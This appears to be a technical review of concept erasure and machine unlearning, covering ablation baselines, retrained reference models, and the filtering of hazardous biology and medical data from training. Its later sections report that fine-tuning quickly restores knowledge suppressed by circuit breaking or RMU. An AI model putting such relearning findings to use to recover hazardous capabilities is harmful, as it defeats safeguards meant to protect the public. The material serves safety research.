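A classifier that has never seen a photograph with grey holes in it may lose accuracy because the holes are unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy for this in 2019, a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new model. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, if the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall much further than when researchers delete the same number at random.

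ROAR trains a new model on data with the inputs already deleted, so the gaps no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. But the new model may solve the task in a different way. If the original model used only the first of two identical inputs, an attribution method is right to give that input all the credit. A model retrained without it can use the second input and do just as well, which makes the correct attribution look worthless. ROAR measures whether the remaining data can make up for what was deleted, while Integrated Gradients measures how an existing model used its inputs.

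Retraining doesn't remove the need to choose a replacement either. Some value has to fill the deleted parts of the input, and the new model may learn from the shape of those parts. ROAR also requires training a new model for every attribution method and every amount of deletion, so researchers have used it mainly at small scale.

### What carries over to erasure

Geiger and colleagues' three conditions are a sensible checklist for an erasure reference. The reference should lack the concept, be something the model could encounter in ordinary use, and change as little else as possible.

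Whether a reference lacks the concept should be tested on the model. An empty prompt looks neutral to a person, as a grey square does, but the model has learned to draw particular things in response to it. Random activations do poorly on the second condition, as does the average activation that linear erasure can produce, which may match no real input. The empty prompt does poorly on the third when someone asks for an English springer on a beach, because it removes the beach along with the dog. A sibling anchor such as the Clumber spaniel comes closer to meeting all three conditions.

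The medical results suggest choosing the substitute separately for each case. No single anchor for "knife" suits every picture, but a good enough generator could supply suitable targets by producing a version of each picture without the knife. In the chest X-ray results, much of the benefit disappeared when the generator wasn't good enough.

In attribution research, blurred baselines did well in tests that used blurring, and the maximum-entropy baseline did well in a test built around maximum entropy. An erasure method that trains a model towards an even spread of probabilities will likewise look good if the test measures how even the spread is, so a fair test needs a reference that the method didn't train on.

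According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it is not a flaw for results to depend on the baseline, as long as researchers state which one they used. It is also acceptable for a report that a concept is "gone" to depend on a baseline, as long as researchers state it.

### What does not carry over

A researcher can compute attributions with a black image as the baseline, then with a healthy one, and keep both results, because attribution leaves the model unchanged. Erasure changes the weights, so the developer has to commit to one target, and everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the result.

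Expected gradients can use many baselines because it calculates the credits for each one separately before averaging them. But training a model towards many targets can pull it towards a point between them, as with the random vectors that Dang and colleagues redrew at every step.

Baselines in attribution and targets in erasure should also be realistic for different reasons. In attribution, a model responds unpredictably to an unrealistic baseline, which makes the measurement unreliable. In erasure, a model may easily learn an unrealistic target, but it then produces unrealistic outputs whenever the concept comes up.

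The most basic difference is that a good contrast for an explanation need not describe ignorance. Someone who has never heard of a collapsed lung and is shown an X-ray of one still sees the dark area, not a healthy lung, but doesn't know what the area means or mistakes it for something else. Semantic missingness changes the input, whereas unlearning is supposed to change the model.

A developer could train a classifier to respond to every diseased X-ray as it responds to a healthy version of the same image. The classifier might still detect the disease but label the patient healthy, which would be suppression.

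## What to put in place of a removed activation

Researchers can also replace the output of a component inside a network, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a part that moves information between words) or a whole layer. They call this *ablation*, and use it to find out what the component contributes. If the network then does worse at a task, the component presumably helped with it. Some erasure methods replace activations in the same way, to remove the concept they carry.

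Neither group can omit the output, because the next layer computes with whatever numbers it receives, and in a standard network no number, including zero, means "missing". If a neuron outputs 10 for most photographs and 0 for wolves, setting it to zero makes the later layers treat every photograph as a wolf.

Developers can train a network to treat zero as a missing output by using dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Text-to-image models learn to handle an empty prompt in a similar way, because developers remove the prompts from random training examples. But *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that retraining with dropout changes the model that researchers wanted to study, and encourages it to spread the same work over many components.

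### Six substitutes

Suppose a component outputs 10 or 12 equally often, and the correct answer always equals its output. The rest of the network passes the number on unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error after each of six kinds of ablation.

| Ablation | What replaces the output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 122 |
| Resample | the component's output for another input, drawn at random | 2 |
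| Mean | the component's average output, 11 | 1 |
| Optimal | the constant that leaves the smallest error, here also 11 | 1 |
| Noise | the true output plus random noise | the variance of the noise |
| Counterfactual | the output for a matched input that differs in the relevant detail | 4, if the matched input always has the other value |

With zero, the error is (10² + 12²) / 2 = 122. A resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, which gives 4 / 2 = 2. The mean is always off by 1. For any constant a, the error is

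$$1+(11-a)^2$$

The 1 is the variance of the component's output, which is the lowest error any constant replacement can achieve, so it measures how much the information contributed. The substitute adds the rest of the error, which is 121 for zero and 1 for resampling.

In the last two rows of the table, unlike the others, the replacement still depends on the input. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25, since most of the information is still there. The counterfactual value is always wrong, but it reveals the true value, because a 12 in this set-up always means that the true value was 10.

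Counterfactual ablation also requires constructing matched inputs. This is easy when changing a name or a year is enough. It is harder for a study of word order or spelling, because the two texts then differ at many positions and the substitute activation brings in many unrelated differences.

### Deleting information and supplying false information

Li and Janson call the loss of a component's information about the input *deletion*, and the effect of a substitute that conveys different information *spoofing*. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss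 is infinite. Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the later layers may respond to it in almost any way.

Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the output with the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, 𝓓 is the data for the task, and 𝓛 measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No substitute that is independent of the input can do less damage. A random substitute does the average of the damage that its possible values would do as constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any damage above this minimum must therefore come from the substitute.

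The mean is the optimal constant when the error is squared and the rest of the network is linear, as in the example with 10 and 12. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Suppose the later layers subtract 11 and square the result. Both 10 and 12 then give 1, so the component carries no information that the network uses. The mean, 11, gives 0, which the intact network never produces, so mean ablation makes the component look important. Fixing the output at 10 instead would leave every prediction unchanged.

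Li and Janson tested how much the choice of replacement matters by ablating the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They measured damage as the divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the intact model's.

| Ablation | Average damage | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this (median component) |
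|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11% |
| Resample | 0.056 | 18% |
| Mean | 0.041 | 33% |
| Counterfactual | 0.030 | 89% |
| Optimal | 0.004 | 100% |

Optimal ablation was bound to do less damage than zero, resample and mean ablation, so the size of the gaps is more informative than the order. For the median component, the substitute caused about two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation did much better for the median component, and it ranked the components by importance in nearly the same order as optimal ablation.

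Researchers also use ablation to test a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is thought to do a particular job. They keep the circuit, replace everything else and check whether the model still does the job. Li and Janson compared circuits that kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Damage was 32 per cent lower for the best circuit they found under optimal ablation than for the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling.

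That result is harder to interpret than the one for single components. The constants are fitted to make the remaining circuit perform as well as possible, and Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms.

### When the choice matters

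*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that substitutes that give similar results on one test can give different results on another. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and identified the components that contributed most to each of its predictions. One test replaced those components and counted how often the prediction changed. The other kept them, replaced everything else, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

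| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components replaced, prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only these components kept, prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The components are necessary for most predictions by the first test, whichever substitute is used, because replacing them always removes a large contribution. By the second test, they are sufficient for a third of the predictions or for almost none, depending on the substitute.

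Oskin's explanation is that most of what this model computes at a given position lowers the score of the word it ends up predicting. The total reduction was typically about twenty times the net increase. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these reductions too, so the word can score higher than in the intact model. The 33 per cent figure therefore makes the circuit look better than it is. But the lower figures may understate the circuit's performance, since the mean and resampled values can add spoofing.

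Some conclusions hold across substitutes even when a particular circuit doesn't. Oskin also ran a search that could choose a new circuit for each substitute. It needed a median of 16 components when everything else at the position was set to zero, and 18 when everything else was replaced with an estimate of what each layer would ordinarily pass on. A small sufficient circuit existed in both cases, though not necessarily the same one.

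Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, found a case in which replacing weights with zero or with the mean had nearly the same effect. They damaged language models by setting weights to zero and compared the resulting errors with those of people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. As a check, they repeated part of the experiment on one model, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using the mean of the whole weight matrix instead of zero. The two substitutes differed by a median of about 2 per cent in how much they disrupted the model's next-word predictions.

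Replacing weights with their average was almost the same as setting them to zero, because positive and negative weights nearly cancel out. The replacement values were only 0.2 per cent as large as the weights they replaced. The kind of average still made a difference. Roll and colleagues compared how damage to attention and damage to feed-forward layers changed the generated text. The contrast between the two under the matrix average had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the contrast under zero. With separate averages for each row or column, the similarity was about 0.4.

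A component's outputs needn't average to zero. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels had outputs between 115 and 143 in size at every position, and each channel's output had a spread of only 0.002 across positions. Replacing such an output with its mean changes almost nothing, while replacing it with zero removes a large constant that later layers may depend on.

The choice between zero and the mean therefore matters most when a component's typical output is far from zero relative to how much it varies. It also matters more when researchers replace nearly the whole network, as in a test of sufficiency, because many small distortions can add up. It matters least when they remove a few components that a prediction depends on heavily.

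### Averaging over which data?

Anyone who erases a concept by overwriting activations with their mean must also choose which data to average over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen data, so whatever is the same for every input stays in the average.

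Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny model built to report what proportion of the letters so far are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its connections is each letter's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves this information and makes the connection look unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides the answer should be a name, and the mean to those who take that for granted and only want to know how the model picks the right name.

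The amount of data used to calculate the means also affects the score. An earlier study of this task used about seven examples of each type of sentence and reported that its circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied the number of sentences and found that the score rose steadily as the number increased. Other reasonable changes to the test gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

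For erasure, the dataset decides what will count as the concept's absence. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 for wolves, 5 for other animals and 0 for landscapes (the figures are illustrative), and a developer replaces its output with a mean:

| Data for the mean | Replacement | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 8 | a wolf |
| Other animals | 5 | an animal that isn't a wolf |
| Landscapes | 0 | no animal |
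| 10% wolves, 40% other animals, 50% landscapes | 2.8 | nothing the model has seen |

Mean replacement gives an activation the same value for every picture, so the activation can no longer be used to tell which pictures show wolves. The meaning of that value depends on the dataset used to compute it. A mean over wolf pictures still represents "wolf", because all of those pictures have it in common. A mean over pictures of a similar animal is close to a sibling anchor, and a mean over scenes without an animal is close to a scene with nothing in the wolf's place. A mean over a mixed dataset, like the one LEACE uses, may match no real input. A developer who reports having removed "wolf" by mean replacement therefore has to name the dataset as well.

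An average can carry information about a single example. Li and Janson noticed this with sentences of different lengths. If only one sentence in the collection has a twentieth word, the average activation at that position is the activation for that sentence. They avoided the problem by pooling the later positions. In unlearning, the same mistake could leave information about a deleted document in the value meant to represent its absence.

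Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that best preserves the model's original predictions on a chosen dataset. If a developer trying to erase the concept "wolf" uses only wolf photographs, the best constant may be one that makes the model answer "wolf" every time. The developer would have to fit the constant to retained data instead, and the result would still depend on which data they kept.

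The rest of the network may also compensate for the edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. In several cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer than before and partly made up for the loss, even though the model was trained without dropout. An activation can therefore hold a neutral value while the model still gives the answer that the edit was meant to remove.

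## How models that never learned a concept respond to it

Several groups have trained models that lack a concept, from small image classifiers to language models with billions of parameters. Their results let us check how closely even splits, refusals and nearby anchors resemble real ignorance.

### The nearest remaining class

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers, leaving out each of the ten classes in turn. The classifiers assigned most of the missing class's images to a few similar classes, rather than distributing them randomly or evenly.

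The researchers turned this into a test. They find the remaining class to which the model assigns most images of the missing class, which for automobiles is trucks. They then fit a simple rule that separates trucks from the other remaining classes using only the model's raw score for "truck", and count how many automobiles the rule classifies as trucks.

| Model | Automobiles that pass as trucks (%) |
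|---|---|
| Retrained without automobiles | 90.1 |
| Tilted target (explained below) | 83.6 |
| Further training on retained images only | 76.7 |
| Random labels | 35.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 |

Retrained models gave similar results on other image collections. They classified about 75 per cent of handwritten 8s as 3s and about 75 per cent of beavers as shrews.

The method in the third row has no target for automobiles. It keeps training the model on the other nine classes and lets its knowledge of automobiles fade, yet it came surprisingly closer to retraining than random labels did, by a wide margin. A method may do better with no target than with a wrong one. However, this method's accuracy on retained images, averaged over the ten classes, was 85.6 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent for retraining.

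### Tilting the old probabilities

The method in the second row starts from the rescaled probabilities, p̃, and shifts them towards similar classes:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\tilde p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j}\tilde p(j\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Here s_y is the similarity between class y and the removed class, β is the strength of the tilt, and the sum runs over the remaining classes. When β is zero, q equals p̃. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with the same average similarity to the removed class, q is the closest to the original model's prediction. The tilt therefore adds one assumption, that a model that never learned the removed class would give more probability to similar classes, and otherwise changes the original model's prediction as little as possible.

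In the wolf example, the retrained model gave dog a probability of 0.97 and truck 0.03. Suppose dog's similarity to wolf is 1 and truck's is 0. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the retrained answer from each candidate, in nats (natural-log units).

| Candidate | Dog | Truck | Distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Rescaled | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
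| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Tilted, β = 2.09 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tilted, β = 4 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The perfect match at β = 2.09 proves nothing on its own, because with only two classes, some value of β reproduces any answer that gives both a positive probability. The retrained figures were also invented, and a developer without a retrained model wouldn't know which β to use. The more useful result is a second proof that, if the retrained model gives similar classes more probability than plain rescaling does, any β between zero and the right value comes closer to retraining than plain rescaling, and so does a β modestly above it.

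The researchers set β to 10 in all their experiments. Because the similarity scores were so close together, this raised truck's weight only from 0.11 to 0.15, but the share of automobiles classified as trucks rose from 47.2 per cent with rescaling to 82.1 per cent. At β = 20, the share reached 98.6 per cent and accuracy on the retained classes dropped to 77.7 per cent. The paper treats a higher share as better, but 98.6 per cent is well above the retrained model's 90.1 per cent.

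Giving each image its own similarity scores made the match worse, at 65.6 per cent. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain that a retrained classifier groups the whole missing class with its neighbouring classes instead of assessing each image separately. Choosing a separate substitute for each image may therefore be good for users but a poor match for how a model that never learned the class behaves.

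Even the tilted models can still be distinguished from retrained ones. An attack designed to tell the two apart was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was right 97 per cent of the time for random labels and 72 per cent for SCRUB. SCRUB classifies hardly any automobiles as "truck", so the two tests evidently measure different things.

### A consistent wrong style

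For models that generate text or pictures, there is no short list of classes to compare. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* proposes a measure called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE (unrelated to the video erasure method of the same name). Let r be the distribution of a retrained model's outputs for a prompt and u the distribution of an unlearned model's. Then

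$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim r}\left[\log\frac{r(x)}{u(x)}\right]+\mathbb E_{x\sim u}\left[\log\frac{u(x)}{r(x)}\right]$$

The first term is large if the unlearned model would rarely produce what the retrained model produces. The second is large if the unlearned model produces things the retrained model wouldn't. Identical models score zero. For language models, the researchers estimate each term from 100 sampled answers per question. For diffusion models, exact probabilities are too hard to compute, so the researchers compare how well the two models remove noise from the same pictures.

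In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on pictures in 50 artistic styles, and other models were trained without the pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. When asked for a Van Gogh, these other models drew in a recognisable style that differed from the dataset's Van Gogh style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Models trained with different random seeds drew in much the same wrong style.

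| Model | Pictures not classified as Van Gogh (%) | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 108.2 |
| Retrained, compared with another seed | 99 | 1.9 |
| ESD | 100 | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 98 | 327.8 |
| SHS | 88 | 149.2 |
| SalUn | 26 | 216.9 |

By the usual test, shown in the first column, ESD and EDiff look as good as retraining. But all four methods ended further from the retrained model than the original model was. ESD and EDiff teach the model to ignore the name of the style and draw pictures with no particular style, as expected from targets based on an empty prompt. The result shows that a model without the style doesn't treat the painter's name as if it were blank. It also makes the removal detectable, because the model loses all style only when someone asks for a Van Gogh.

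The agreement between seeds may overstate how predictably models respond to a concept they never learned. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was almost certainly trained on Van Gogh's paintings before any fine-tuning. If the retrained models started from the same weights, as the description suggests, they may all have retained some of his real style, which would be consistent with the waves and the blues.

### Plausible guesses about an invented father

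The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem because it uses fictitious authors. The researchers asked three retrained models what the father of one of these authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, did for a living. In the dataset, he was a civil engineer. The models' answers were similar in kind, all respectable occupations, but differed much more in which occupation was likely. One model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30 per cent and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" about 15 per cent. The other two gave the videographer 6 and 0.2 per cent, and the dermatologist 41 and 18 per cent.

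After unlearning with NPO, the model assigned the videographer a probability of about one in 80 billion and typically gave long, rambling answers. After gradient ascent, it repeated the word "narratives". After training with another method to prefer refusals, the model's most likely replies included one that said it didn't know and two that correctly called the father a civil engineer.

FADE measures how much a model differs from a retrained one, and no method brought it down to the level found between two retrained models. NPO and the refusal method levelled off far above that. Gradient ascent moved further away as training went on, with or without extra training on retained data. The original model, which knows every answer, can have a lower FADE score than a model that has unlearned them, because it still writes sentences about people's jobs and gives the wrong jobs some probability, while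 a model that keeps producing "narratives" gives them almost none. A high FADE score therefore doesn't show that any knowledge is left.

The same experiments showed that a large improvement in TOFU's forget quality, which the paper reports as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, does not necessarily mean progress in forgetting. After gradient ascent on two authors, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited the original answers word for word. When the test used the original answers instead of the usual paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05. The model never passed the test, however, since −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

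### Leaving out a whole subject

A TOFU retain model lacks knowledge of only a few invented people. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about a whole subject, biological threats, from the training data and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the collection.

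The researchers tested the filtered models on the biology part of WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, where blind guessing should give 25, so they left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance in that version and somewhat better when they could compare the options, probably in part because some clues remained. The filtered models showed no noticeable decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

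The comparison was with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that its activations for hazardous texts point in directions unrelated to the original ones. On ordinary questions, the two approaches were about equally good at preventing correct answers. Three further tests separated them:

- Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly brought the knowledge back in the circuit-broken models but made no difference to the filtered ones.
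- Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous texts, more than ten times as much as models treated after training.
- When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it and circuit-broken models mostly couldn't.

The last result seems the most informative about absence. Someone who has never studied a subject can still read a page about it and answer a question on that page. A model that can't do this has lost more than its knowledge of the subject, or has learned to avoid it. A developer may still want the model to fail in this way, since a filtered model with a search tool can look up what it doesn't know.

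O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents, subtly in one version and drastically in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This slowed later relearning slightly at best, and often raised scores on questions testing hazardous knowledge. They suspect that the texts drew the model's attention to biology and helped it exploit patterns in the test, and that documents altered one at a time did not give the model a coherent false belief.

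### What ignorance sounds like

Multiple-choice scores don't show what a model writes about a concept it never learned. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. They then asked the largest models common health questions. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. Another language model rated their answers to the health questions about a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as correct.

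Some answers were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer among the causes of dry lips without mentioning any more likely causes. Others had nothing to do with the question. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

Repetition of this kind usually counts as a sign that unlearning has damaged a model, but here it came from a model that had never been trained on medicine. How a model responds to a concept it never learned seems to depend on how much else is missing. A model that lacks one novelist can imitate what it learned about hundreds of others, so it invents a plausible father for that novelist. A small model that lacks a whole science has much less to imitate, though a larger one might well produce more fluent nonsense.

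A model with a very broad gap in its training data can still give coherent answers if the remaining data are rich enough. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained only on texts from before 1931. According to The Decoder's article on "an LLM that knows nothing after 1930", the model expresses doubt that there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. It fills the gap with the nearest thing it has learned, much as the classifier does with trucks. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* points out that the model can also say that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933, so some later text must have got into the training data.

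None of this suggests that models admit ignorance by default, but they can be trained to. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced with a blank marker then refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused few others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A simple probe identified medical tokens from the filtered models' activations nearly as well as from the unfiltered model's, though it was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently distinguish medical text from other text despite having learned little medicine, so they would fail a standard of absence that forbids any trace of the topic.

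### Worse than ignorant

A model can do worse on a subject than one that was never trained on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data with most medical documents removed and compared two ways of suppressing medical knowledge further. One applies RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector, after training. The other interrupts training every 50 steps for a step of gradient ascent on medical texts. The table shows their largest models, which have about a billion parameters. Losses are given as increases over a model trained on unfiltered data, and the last column gives the amount of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

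| Training | Added loss on medical answers | Added loss on biology answers | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtered data, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtered data with gradient ascent throughout | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Applying RMU to the filtered model nearly quadrupled the added loss on medical answers. The filtered model had relatively little medical knowledge left to remove, so most of that increase can't be forgetting in any ordinary sense, and RMU hardly slowed relearning. Gradient ascent during training produced a similar loss, but relearning then took 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Both methods produced models that behave less like one that never learned medicine than the filtered model does.

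Rathi and Radford found a similar mismatch when they applied RMU to a model trained on medical text. After RMU, the model started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models. Even so, at 1.8 billion parameters it needed only one-thirteenth as much text to catch up as the model trained with medical tokens removed.

### When ignorance is not what a developer wants

Leaving data out also removes whatever else a model would have learned from it. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch with and without 11 restricted categories, including weapons and well-known characters. When asked for a restricted concept, the model trained on all the data drew it 56.4 per cent of the time, and the model trained without those categories drew it 5.9 per cent of the time. But the second model also followed ordinary prompts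 less well, scoring 79.3 on one benchmark compared with the first model's 84.2. The first model had presumably learned something about metal, light and how people hold things from the pictures of weapons.

Their alternative is to train on everything but confine the restricted concepts to a part of the network that the developer can detach. The resulting model scored 82.3 on ordinary prompts and drew restricted concepts 13.3 per cent of the time. By design, it doesn't meet the retraining standard, because it has learned useful things from pictures that a retrained model would never have seen. Many developers would still prefer it if they could tolerate the higher rate of restricted pictures.

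*ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that filtering a dual-use concept out of a language model's training data also removes the concept's harmless uses. A hospital chatbot, for example, needs to know about infections even though someone could misuse that knowledge. The filter also has to find the right documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) considers labeling data accurately at scale the critical difficulty, and cites work in which filtering failed when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. Even the image generator trained without restricted pictures drew the restricted concept in about one of every 17 requests. That rate alone can't show whether the cause was missed labels, mistakes by the model that judged the pictures, or an ability to assemble the concept from permitted parts.

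For tendencies such as toxicity, filtering the training data may not work at all. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which, after safety training, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that needs no particular knowledge. A model that has never read an insult can still put one together from ordinary words.
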